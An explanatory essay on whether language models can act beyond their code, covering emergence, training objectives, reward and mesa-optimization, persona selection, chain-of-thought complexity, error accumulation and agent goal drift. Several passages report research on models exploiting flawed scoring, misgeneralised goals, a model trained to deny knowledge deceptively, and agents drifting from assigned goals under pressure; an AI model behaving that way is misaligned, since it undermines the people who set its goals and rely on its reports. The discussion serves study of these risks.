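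Mathematicians still can't explain why this always seems to happen. The highway conjecture is that the ant eventually reaches the highway from every starting grid with a finite number of black squares. Lutfalla (2025), in *Sideways on the highways*, reports little progress in proving or disproving it. For starting grids with one black square near the ant, the irregular phase mostly lasts between 1,000 and 100,000 steps, according to *Ants on the highway* (2024), and no simulation has yet given a reason to doubt the conjecture.

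As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out when the highway begins is to run the ant, so the highway's appearance is a good example of Bedau's weak emergence. Once the highway has begun, we can work out the ant's progress with one division and one multiplication instead of a simulation. By step 1,000,000, the ant will have completed about 9,500 cycles and moved about 19,000 squares along each axis.

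An ant's behaviour can depend as much on the starting grid as on the rules. Lutfalla studied ants with more than two colours and found one that builds a diagonal highway, builds a horizontal one, or circles forever around a growing rectangle, depending on the starting pattern. So an observer who knows all the rules and has long experience of what they usually produce may still be surprised by what the ant does from a new starting pattern.

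### The case for neural networks

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík applies these ideas to language models at length. He begins with what he calls "creation without understanding", meaning that engineers deliberately built these networks but can't fully explain how or why they work. The individual units are not hard to understand, but when a network learns to recognise cats, including cats in pictures that weren't in its training data, the ability is a property of the whole network and not of any single unit or layer.

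Havlík gives two reasons why nobody can deduce such an ability from the units. First, the network is nonlinear. If every layer only multiplied and added, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single layer, and the network couldn't learn anything complicated. Second, training is extremely sensitive to the starting weights. He cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen (2021), who found that changing one of these weights by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have the same effect as replacing them all with new random ones.

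He concludes that the model's abilities cannot be derived analytically from the behaviour of its units, nor the units' behaviour from the abilities, and calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible". He compares networks with grid systems like Langton's ant and suggests, "hypothetically", that Bedau's principle applies to networks too. For networks he prefers the term "realisation" to "simulation", because we find out what a network will be able to do by training it.

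Havlík considers the abilities emergent whether or not they appear suddenly. He argues that if people had only ever built very large models, they would have had no small ones for comparison, but the abilities would still have arisen from the same internal causes. He thinks these abilities include understanding meaning and "perhaps also intentionality", which would be a large part of cognition.

In an explainer for policymakers, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. People design a car part by part, so somebody can explain how each part contributes, but they design only the simple structure and the training algorithm of a neural network. CSET therefore holds that every ability and internal property a network acquires is emergent, and that developers discover what a new model can do after training it.

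This is mostly right, and it fits the earlier observation that the written software determines very little of a model's behaviour. But "every" is too strong. CSET describes emergence as difficulty in working out the whole from its parts, and a learned ability can be easy to work out. The nine-weight table learned through training to follow "tick" with "tock", yet anybody can read that prediction from three numbers. CSET's contrast also leaves out the data and the reward, which developers often choose to produce a particular ability, as in instruction tuning.

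If nearly everything a large model learns is emergent, the word also doesn't distinguish abilities that worry people, such as breaking into computers, from ordinary ones, such as spelling correctly.

A more selective definition appears in notes from 1990 that Chalmers attached to his 2002 paper. He considered the idea that emergence occurs when a designed system has interesting properties outside its designer's goals. His example was an operating system that became overloaded at about 35 users, although the number 35 appeared nowhere in the design. This is close to what many people mean when they say a model has gone beyond its code. But the definition is about a program departing from someone's intentions, not from its code, and an overloaded operating system is still running its program.

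### From "emergent" to "departs from the code"

One tempting argument is that a language model does things its code doesn't account for, because its abilities are emergent and a system's parts don't account for what is emergent in it.

"Account for" has two senses in this argument. In weak emergence, the parts fail to account for the whole only in the sense that nobody can work out the whole from the parts without running the system. For behaviour to depart from the code, the parts would have to leave the outcome undetermined or determine a different one. Bedau's definition excludes this, because a state is weakly emergent only if it can be derived from the system's rule and its external conditions. Calling an ability weakly emergent in his sense therefore implies that it follows from the program and its inputs.

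Chalmers makes the same point about cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow simple rules. Their patterns may be unexpected, but they are "straightforwardly deducible" from the rules and the starting state. In his 1990 notes, he lists neural networks among the cases where the high-level properties are deducible, "perhaps with great difficulty".

Havlík's view is harder to classify. He says that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic and that its apparent indeterminism is an illusion, which implies that its behaviour cannot depart from its code. But he also says that nobody can deduce how a network generalises from a description of each neuron's activity, "in principle and even more so in practice". Taken literally, "in principle" makes this a claim of strong emergence.

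This view is false as a claim about behaviour. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and accepts up to 1,000 of them at a time, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts. Nobody could try them all, but the number is finite, and the weights fix the model's probabilities for each one. Someone with unlimited time could calculate the full list of probabilities and would then know exactly how the model responds to every input, including inputs unlike any in its training data. Havlík may mean that such a list would explain nothing. That is a much better argument, but it is about understanding and gives no reason to think the model does anything its weights don't determine.

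### What strong emergence would require of a computer

Even strong emergence would not always make a language model's behaviour depart from its code. Chalmers distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence, and that it is a quality. On his view, complete knowledge of a brain's physics would not reveal what seeing red is like. Such a quality could exist without affecting anything at the lower level, so a language model that was conscious in this way could still produce exactly the tokens that its weights and the random draws determine.

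A model would need emergent behaviour, which Chalmers links to downward causation, to depart from its code. Some high-level pattern in the network would have to change what its parts do, under a law that applies only when the pattern is present. The third premise of the argument from determination, that the state of the software and hardware fixes the arithmetic they perform, would then be false. For example, a multiplication that gives 12 on a test bench would have to give a different result inside a sufficiently large or well-trained network, even though the chip had no fault.

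Engineers could look for this, but comparing two complete runs might miss it, because if the new law applied to the pattern, both runs would deviate in the same way. Engineers would have to record the inputs to one small calculation inside the model, repeat that calculation on its own and compare the answers. They would also have to rule out rounding, compiler bugs and broken hardware as causes of any mismatch. The mismatches engineers have traced so far, such as the different answers at temperature zero, had ordinary causes of these kinds.

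None of the writers who defined these terms claims that this happens in computers. Bedau grants that strong emergence is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no thriving research that depends on it. Chalmers doesn't know whether downward causation exists, but thinks quantum measurement is the most likely place for it. CSET says in a footnote that definitions of the strong kind "certainly do not apply to deep learning". *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) reports that scientists who speak of emergence almost always mean the weak kind.

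Some people do claim strong emergence for digital computers. *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* (2019) gives the example of an autopilot instructed to reduce engine power if the aircraft is too high. The laws governing electrons contain nothing about aircraft, but the instruction determines where electrons flow in the chip, and a different program would send them elsewhere. *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020) calls this a convincing case of strong emergence in Chalmers's sense, because basic physics alone can't yield the program's logical branching.

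Chalmers's definition, however, covers what follows from all the low-level truths, including those about the electrical charges that store the program in memory. The branching does seem to follow from those charges and the laws together. Even if this is strong emergence, it doesn't support the view that a model departs from its code, because the higher level that controls the electrons is the code itself, and the machine is following it.

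A more careful defender could say that higher-level principles complement the lower-level laws and never override them, a position that *The problem of what exists* attributes to some strong emergentists. This requires the lower level to leave more than one outcome open at some point. In a language model, the obvious candidate is the random draw, provided it comes from a physical source and not from a seed. Some unknown principle could then in theory favour certain tokens without making any multiplication incorrect. But a token with a probability of 0.44 would then appear noticeably more or less often than 44 times in 100, which researchers could detect by counting. The abilities also can't depend on random draws, because a model can still translate French at temperature zero, where there are none.

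Another possible defence is that some facts about a system can't be deduced from its rules, even in principle. Gajardo, Moreira and Goles, in *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, proved that the ant can carry out any computation if it starts on a suitable infinite grid. It follows that no algorithm can answer every question about its future, such as whether a given pattern will ever appear. This limit applies to questions about an endless run. Any particular step, even the trillionth, can be worked out by applying the two rules that many times, and any particular token from a language model can likewise be worked out by carrying out the model's computation.

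Some critics of AI think the design of digital computers rules out anything stronger. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) contrasts living cells, which produce their own enzymes and so build the machinery they run on, with software, which doesn't produce the chip that executes it. To escape this limit, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals, using materials far more flexible than today's. Even then, it isn't clear why the new hardware wouldn't determine what the machine does.

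The view is easier to defend as a claim about explanation than as a claim that behaviour departs from the code. Suppose someone asks why a white square far out on the diagonal in Langton's ant turned black at step 1,000,000. A list of the ant's million turns answers the question, but "the highway reached it" is a better answer, and it also predicts which squares come next. High-level explanations of a language model might similarly be better than a list of its multiplications, but someone has to find them first. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* summarises work by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who for this reason want evidence of simplified structure inside a network before they call its abilities emergent.

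## The view that training shapes behaviour without putting its objective inside the model

On a third view, a language model's training objective describes how developers made the model and reveals much less about what it does now. This applies even though people expect to learn how a model will behave from phrases like "just predicting the next word" or, for one trained by reinforcement learning, "just wants reward". Training uses the objective to select weights, and afterwards the model does whatever those weights compute. The objective can strongly shape the weights, but it plays no part in a run, so it can't constrain the model during the run and the model can't gradually escape its control.

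### Why running a model doesn't change its fit

Let θ stand for all of a model's weights and D for its training distribution, meaning the passages of text that training draws on and how often each comes up. If ℓ(θ, x) is the loss on a single passage x, the expected loss is the average over D:

L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, x)], with x drawn from D

Only θ and D appear on the right-hand side. Training lowers L by changing θ, while running leaves θ as it was. If θ₀ is the set of weights when training ends and θₙ is the set after n runs, then

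θₙ = θ₀, so L(θₙ) = L(θ₀) for every n

The model fits its objective exactly as well after a million conversations as it did before the first one. The loss measured on a sample of text varies slightly from sample to sample, but the expected loss it estimates does not change. The same is true of expected reward in reinforcement learning, as long as the tasks and the scoring stay the same.

The input can change, though. Let D′ be another distribution, such as the questions real users ask, and let L′(θ) be the expected loss over it. If L′(θ) is much higher than L(θ), the model will seem to have got worse. But the gap L′(θ) − L(θ) depends only on the weights and the two distributions, so for any given D′ it was already this large when training ended.

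For example, the three-token model from earlier had a loss of 0.551 on "tick tock" after one training step. Suppose its users write "tick stop" instead. The model gives "stop" a probability of 0.212, so its loss on their text is 1.551. The gap of 1 equals the weight for "tock" (0.667) minus the weight for "stop" (−0.333), so anyone could have calculated it from the table before the model had users.

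Because a model has billions of weights and can receive inputs nobody has thought of, the gap can stay hidden for months and then look like a change in the model. A long run is one way to uncover it, since the context fills with the model's own output, which may be unlike anything in the training text.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) make the same point about the objective itself in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They write that once training is over, the output of the trained system "no longer depends on the base objective", their name for the training objective. Systems that keep updating their weights in use are the exception. *Two notions of a goal* observes that, once deployed, an agent with a training cut-off only optimises its actions, whereas continual learners, such as human beings, choose actions and learn from the results at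 the same time.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that a model has "got away from its objective" could mean that it has stopped fitting the objective. The argument above rules this out for a model with fixed weights. The speaker has instead noticed a new kind of input or a change in the surrounding software, as when Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning.

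Or they could mean that the model never fitted its objective perfectly, which is true of every language model. Even an ideal predictor couldn't bring the loss to zero, because a phrase like "So long and thanks for" can continue in several ways, and actual models do worse than an ideal predictor.

They could also mean that the model never represented the objective as a goal. That is, nothing inside it describes the objective and chooses outputs by how well they would score. A model can fit its objective very well without having such a goal. With enough training on "tick tock", the three-token model's loss would get arbitrarily close to zero, but the model would still be a table of nine numbers containing no information about losses.

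Only the last of these is controversial for large models. A large network has room for a description of its training objective, so whether it contains one depends on what training tends to produce.

### Levels of optimisation

The blogger Scott Alexander argues that calling an AI "just a next-token predictor" confuses the process that built the system with what the system does. His essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) responds to readers who accept that developers also use fine-tuning and human feedback but see these as additions to a machine that basically predicts tokens.

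Alexander compares a language model with a person. Evolution selected human genomes for survival and reproduction. A genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to a theory called predictive coding, a brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when the prediction is wrong. This leaves the person with useful knowledge, such as how to add and what tigers tend to do. In this comparison, AI companies take the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of predicting sensory input.

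Alexander thinks it is a mistake to expect a model's internal workings to consist of statistics about which token usually follows which, just as it is a mistake to expect a person doing a sum to be thinking about reproduction. Reproduction explains why people have brains, but a monk can even use his brain to choose celibacy.

His best evidence comes from a study of next-token prediction itself, in which researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network has to track how far along the line it is. A single number that rises with each character would be too coarse, and a separate dimension for every possible position would use about 100 dimensions for one small task. The network instead uses six dimensions, in which the positions lie along a helix, and it rotates such curves to compare the quantities they represent, which is very different from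 listing how often a line break follows each word.

The example shows that an objective of predicting tokens doesn't dictate how a network predicts them. Alexander goes further and says that, one level up from the helices, the processes in people and in AIs both look like "good, normal thinking". One well-studied mechanism can't establish that. His account of people also depends on predictive coding being roughly right, and he admits to oversimplifying it. The deflationary phrase is still true of the network's final output, which is a score for every possible next token, but it doesn't describe how the network arrives at those scores.

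### Reward as an update to the weights

Reinforcement learning seems a harder case, because the word "reward" suggests something that the model receives and wants. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with reward doesn't in general produce reward optimizers. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A person like this would give up pizza for the reward signal that usually comes with eating it.

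The mathematics of REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms he has in mind, shows why. After the model produces token y in context c and earns reward R, the weights change by

Δθ = η × R × (slope of log p(y | c) with respect to θ)

where η is the step size. The reward is a multiplier in the training program. It makes the update larger or smaller, and the model never has to read it.

This can be applied to the three-token model with all its weights at zero, using a step size of 1 and a reward of 1 if the model produces "tock" after "tick" and 0 otherwise. If the software draws "tock", the weight for "tock" rises by 0.667 and the other two fall by 0.333 each. One step of next-token prediction produced the same weights, although its objective was to predict a text rather than to earn a reward. Nothing in the table could therefore reveal which objective was used to make it, let alone pursue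 that objective.

Turner's example of a more capable system is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to that action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Suppose the robot later works out that the button causes these updates. It could press the button itself, but that would make it press the button more in future, and nothing in its training so far has strengthened decisions made in order to be updated. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater" to make the point easier to see.

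Turner argues that selecting for networks that get a lot of reward need not produce networks that seek it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, he says, but mostly didn't produce animals that aim at genetic fitness. And if reward arrives in training exactly when the trash reaches the can, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for getting trash into cans. Mathematicians have proved that some algorithms do converge on the reward-maximising policy, but he points out that the proofs require the agent to explore far more than any real agent could. If people had to explore that much, he says, their own learning algorithm could force them to cross the world to try cocaine.

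Turner accepts that reward can become a goal. He thinks some people care about it for its own sake, and he expects capable agents to acquire weaker, secondary values about reward. In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from reward without learning a model of the world to plan with. He also wrote that he hadn't analysed what happens when the training starts from a pretrained language model.

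That is a large gap, since most reinforcement learning on chatbots starts from a pretrained model. Turner says the most direct way for an agent to become a reward optimizer is for training to strengthen reward-directed thoughts it already has. Pretraining data includes a great deal of text about exams, graders and people who game them, so a pretrained model may well have such thoughts. Critics also point out that current models sometimes exploit flaws in how developers score their answers. The models may do this because they are pursuing a high score, or because those particular tricks earned reward in training, so the behaviour fits both accounts. To tell these apart, researchers would need to see what a model does when the familiar tricks no longer lead to reward and some unfamiliar action does.

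### When training produces an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues had already explained how a trained network might come to have a goal of its own. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Behaviour alone can't show whether a system does this. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well without optimising anything itself, because a person searched for a design that would work.

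Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If the network it finds also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below") and call the objective that guides its search the mesa-objective. Programmers write the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to work well enough during training.

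They illustrate the danger with a maze. During training every door in the maze is red, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Compare two rules:

O₁ = 1 if the agent reached a door, otherwise 0

O₂ = 1 if the agent reached something red, otherwise 0

If the doors are the only red things in the training mazes, the two rules give the same reward in every episode. They therefore produce the same updates, and no amount of extra training in those mazes can favour an agent that seeks doors over one that seeks red things. If someone then puts the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may head skilfully for the wrong thing. The fault would have been in the weights all along. (Experiments with this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, concern what training does to behaviour.)

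This is about as close as a serious theory comes to saying that a model can develop purposes beyond its programming. But a mesa-optimizer would still be executing its weights. Hubinger and colleagues described it as the network itself running a particular kind of algorithm, and warned against picturing a separate agent that has emerged inside the network. They explained how mesa-optimizers could arise but didn't show that any language model is one, and they described the conditions that lead to them as "very poorly understood". They also offered the comparison with evolution, which Alexander and Turner both rely on, only as an evocative analogy that wouldn't survive close scrutiny.

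### The persona selection model

If a chatbot's weights contain neither a wish to predict text nor a wish for reward, they may mostly contain a character, as *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes. Predicting stories, speeches and forum arguments requires a model of the people in them, including what those people believe and want, so pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. All three authors work on these systems at Anthropic, and they say the general idea is not original to them.

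On this account, a training example matters for what it implies about the Assistant. The network in effect becomes more inclined to simulate the sort of character who would have given the answer in the example. This explains some otherwise bizarre results. After developers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, it also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. The same reasoning may also explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly in general.

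Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. Researchers found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how Assistant-like its current character is. This direction exists before the later training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters.

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour this explains. They describe a range of possibilities:

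- At one end, the network is an alien creature, a "shoggoth", that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own and could drop the act.
- At the other end, it works like an operating system that merely runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the character.
- In between, a simple mechanism might learn to switch between characters, in a way that serves an aim none of them has.

They illustrate the last possibility with two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about nothing after 2020. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Both would give users the same denials and satisfy the training objective equally well, but only the first involves a dishonest character.

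One experiment counts against the view that a chatbot remains a pure predictor of text. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose between asking an innocuous probability problem and asking for help poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the message rather than reply to it. It chose the coin result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. It showed the same bias across 50 versions of the test, while the pretrained model behind it typically gave the two sides about equal chances. A good predictor of text has no reason to expect a coin flip to favour the harmless task. Later training must therefore have changed more than how the model writes the Assistant's replies, though the Assistant's traits could simply be affecting other text, without a separate agent (a "shoggoth")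 behind the Assistant.

It is still unclear how much later training adds. Marks and colleagues cite one comparison in which under 1% of the features found were specific to the later-trained model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) suggests that a small change can have a large effect. A base model became more accurate on mathematics problems when a sparse selection of its tokens was replaced with those chosen by its reinforcement-trained version. Using fixed rules to insert more reflective words like "Wait" did not reproduce the gain. The gain depended on making particular choices at the right moments, and many of those choices were unrelated to reflective words.

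### Traces of the objective in behaviour

Even if the training objective isn't inside the model, its effects were once easy to detect in what the model does. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted from the objective alone where language models would fail, and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. (Autoregression here means predicting the next word from the words before it.) Their main prediction was that a model would do better when the right answer was probable text, even on mechanical tasks where probability should make no difference.

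The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, swapped in unlikely words to make a less probable set, and then shuffled the words in those sentences to make a very improbable set, with sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" One task used shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The table gives some results for GPT-4. The counting figures come from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), a later summary by several of the same researchers.

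| Task | Favourable case | Accuracy | Unfavourable case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Probable answer | 51% | Improbable answer | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probable answer | 97% | Improbable answer | 53% |
| Encode a sentence by shifting 13 places | Probable input | 21% | Improbable input | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Usual rules | 42% | A rare variant | 23% |
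| Count letters | The answer is 30 | 97% | The answer is 29 | 17% |

The mistakes were often fluent. Given a cipher with the unusual shift of 12, GPT-4 turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for an input is equivalent to finding the output with the highest value of

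P(input | output) × P(output)

For a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, which would make the second irrelevant. But a trained network only estimates the first factor. Suppose its estimate is 0.9 for the right sentence and 0.1 for a wrong one, and the wrong sentence is 20 times more common in ordinary text. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so the wrong sentence scores higher.

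These results no longer show what current models can do, and in 2023 the researchers claimed only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models can't manage them. The tendency persisted, though, in the first models trained to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview. The model's accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The rarity of the task mattered much less than before. On acronyms, the model scored 100% using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second, though it produced far more reasoning tokens for the second. When the researchers made the sorting task harder by starting every word with *i*, the model again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order.

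Later work finds related patterns with different tests. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions with different answers. The best models were almost perfect on the classics and much worse on the altered versions, often because they gave the original puzzle's solution. Prompts that told them to think in a structured way helped but didn't close the gap. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that explicit reasoning generally made models more robust on counterintuitive probability problems. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) asked small Gemma and Llama models which shift had produced a string of random letters. Each model clearly favoured its own particular shifts, even though all shifts were equally likely.

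So the objective does show in behaviour, and Alexander's argument doesn't mean that a model's training reveals nothing about it. But McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model calculates the two factors in Bayes' rule, or that it is trying to produce probable text. Ku and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system has to solve and the steps it uses to solve it. The Bayesian argument concerns the problem, and Alexander's helices are among the steps.

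McCoy and colleagues draw a comparison with the human back. Some biologists trace lower back pain to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. That history explains the pain, even though people with bad backs are not trying to walk on four legs. GPT-4's trouble with the number 29 likewise came from its training. It was already in the weights at release, and running the model for longer would not have made it better or worse.

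## Whether running a model for longer changes what it does

Running a model doesn't change its weights or how well they fit the training objective, but its behaviour can still change a great deal over a long run. Writing more text lets a model solve problems that it can't solve in one step. A longer run also adds more of the model's own mistakes, and more pressure from other people, to the context it responds to.

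### What more tokens make possible

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has 80 layers. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but it needs the results of the layer below, so the model does 80 rounds of calculation per token however hard the question is.

Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, then asks a model for the final order. A model that has to answer at once could reduce the rounds of computation by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays fixed. A model that is allowed to write before it answers doesn't need this shortcut. It can write down the order after each swap, so each step requires only the latest order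 and the next swap.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much it helps a transformer to write tokens before it answers. The limit on these tokens varies between cases, but the weights stay fixed throughout a run. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | Example for n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
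|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in the class TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | At most the problems in the class L |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Every regular language, among other things |
| Up to any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 (n²) | Exactly the class P |

TC⁰ is the set of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The gates are simple, such as ones that take a majority vote of their inputs. TC⁰ includes adding up a list of numbers, but almost certainly not following the cups or working out whether you can drive from one address to another through a network of one-way streets.

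L contains the problems a computer can solve with a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of n, which is little more than it takes to store a position in the text. A regular language is a set of texts that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading each text once from start to finish. A machine that tracks the order of five cups needs 120 states, one for each order. P contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route.

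These results concern idealised transformers with the best possible weights. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that numerical precision rises slightly as the text gets longer, and their positive results need small changes to the standard architecture. Some of the differences between classes depend on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The theorems also don't show whether training would find the right weights. They do show that a fixed model can become able to solve a problem just by running for longer. This is probably the best support for the idea that time alone makes a model more capable, but the weights still determine the probabilities of every token.

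What the model writes matters as well as how much it writes. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), transformers that produced filler tokens before answering did as well on certain tasks as transformers that wrote out their reasoning. Yet even n² filler tokens leave a transformer inside TC⁰, because they don't carry a result from one step to the next. Written reasoning does carry results forward, so it serves as memory the model can change. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) points out that a general-purpose computer needs such memory and that a single pass through the network lacks it. (Langton's ant uses its grid in much the same way.) Experiments in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) suggest that models store intermediate values in the tokens of their written reasoning, though the experiments covered only two artificial tasks and one small model.

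### How errors build up

Every extra step is also another chance to go wrong. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and it never corrects a mistake. It then gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. For a model that is 99% reliable,

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

so it completes a hundred-step task without an error only about 37% of the time. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

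The same formula can also support optimism, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, pointed out. The chance of a perfect run falls to one half after

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. At 99% reliability this is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. An improvement that hardly registers on a test of single steps therefore makes the model reliable for tasks ten times as long. Correcting mistakes has a similar effect. If the 99% model caught and repaired nine out of ten of its errors, its chance of getting through a hundred steps would rise from 37% to about 90%.

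Sinha and colleagues then tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and everything the model needed was in the context. They tried Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, and all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15 even the best model had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns kept falling as the task went on.

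Models could become less accurate over a long run because long contexts are hard to use, or because their earlier mistakes lead them to make new ones. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones, or with a chosen proportion of wrong ones, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the models were still less accurate than at the start, so length explained part of the decline. But the more errors the researchers inserted, the less accurate the models became. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

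Very large models, with over 200 billion weights, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse after a history with errors. Each model kept the same weights, so only the context differed between these tests. Sinha and colleagues think this happens because models generally tend to produce a likely continuation of the text. After a record full of errors, another error is a likely continuation.

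Models trained to reason before answering mostly did not show this effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong as when every one was correct. This may be because reinforcement learning made them less likely to continue a pattern, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they worked out each turn afresh.

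The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out their reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get past six. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and newer models can probably do more. Adding up a list is in TC⁰, so a transformer could in principle do it without writing anything out. The models therefore struggled with seven numbers because of the weights that training had found, not because of the limits that Merrill and Sabharwal describe.

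### Longer reasoning and scattered mistakes

When a model fails at a long task, it may fail in the same way every time or differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which is more common by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, its error is all bias. If its answers vary from run to run, some of the error is variance. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

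The researchers ran each model at least 30 times on every question, with new random sampling each time. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt between runs. Each model's weights stayed the same throughout.

On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. That could be because harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared different runs of the same question. Variance's share of the error was larger in the longer half of the runs than in the shorter half, while accuracy was about the same. Length may still not be the cause, because giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced this share in all but one of them. Averaging several answers also reduced it.

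Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, a model that runs for a long time will more often behave erratically than pursue a goal of its own. But their measure compares runs with each other, so it can't show whether the model pursued a goal in any single run. A model that skilfully pursued a harmful goal in one run out of ten, and behaved well in the other nine, would score as largely incoherent.

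The measure is also a proportion, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If a model's total error fell from 0.40 to 0.10 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.06, its error-incoherence would rise from 25% to 60%, even though both the variance and the rest of the error had fallen.

### Agents that lose sight of their instructions

An agent can carry out every step competently and still end up working towards the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal drift, and they usually study it in agents whose weights don't change.

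In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The standing instructions gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without directly telling it to switch. The researchers scored drift by what the agent bought. An agent that put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its assigned goal without this pressure, and 60% with it, had a drift score of 0.2.

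All four models drifted. When the instructions merely stated the goal, scores over 30 rounds of trading ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Stronger wording, which told the agent that this was its only goal, greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder version, the agent first pursued profit as a means to an end and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always went back to buying the right stocks, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

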